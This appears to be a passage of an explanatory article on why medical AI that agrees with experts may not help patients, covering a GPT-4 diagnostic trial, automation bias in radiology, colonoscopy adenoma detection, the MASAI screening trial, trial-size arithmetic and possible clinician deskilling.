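For an AI that agrees with experts to benefit patients, it must also be correct, clinicians must make better decisions because of it, and those decisions must improve patients' health. An AI can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

A biopsy or follow-up can show whether an AI that agrees with experts is also accurate. In the earlier example of an AI that learned from radiologists to treat small tumours as harmless, follow-up would have exposed the mistake when the tumours grew.

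An accurate AI may not change what doctors decide. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, although the model on its own scored 92%. The model was released in 2023 and the cases were not real patients, so the figures may not apply to current systems in a clinic. But the trial showed that little of the model's accuracy reached the doctors' answers, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

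Working with an AI can also make decisions worse. In the studies Sánchez reviews, people read images much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when it missed a cancer. A standalone test counts each such case as one error by the AI, but in practice the error may also mislead a radiologist who would otherwise have been right. How often this happens depends on how much radiologists trust the software, so only a study of people using it can measure the effect.

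Better detection may not improve health. In a trial of 685 people having a colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of people with AI support and 40.4% without it. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Many small adenomas never become cancers, and the trial did not measure how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

Good results at a later step don't establish good performance at an earlier one either. MASAI found that AI-supported screening had a non-inferior rate of interval cancers, but this doesn't establish that the AI reads mammograms as well as a radiologist. The radiologists may have caught its mistakes, and the AI may have helped mainly by directing their attention to the riskiest mammograms. A hospital would need separate evidence to use the AI without radiologists.

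Deaths are the most important outcome in cancer screening, but a trial large enough to measure AI's effect on them is probably not feasible. About 2.1 million British women have breast screening each year, and it prevents about 1,300 deaths, or about 6 per 10,000 women screened, according to figures that 张 quotes from the University of Cambridge. Suppose AI support increased this benefit by a tenth, and that without it 2 in 1,000 women in a trial would die of breast cancer during follow-up. A trial with 90% power to detect the improvement would need almost 12 million women in each group.

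Researchers therefore rely on interval cancers, which are more common than deaths and appear sooner. These are cancers that screening failed to catch, and doctors often find them at a later stage, so they are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for deaths. A drop in interval cancers would save few lives if most of the extra cancers caught at screening were slow-growing. Deaths could also fall without such a drop if AI support caught the most aggressive cancers.

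Effects can also change after a trial ends. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have caused the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a trial comparing AI support with ordinary practice at the outset would not have detected the loss, and later trials would compare AI with weaker human readers.
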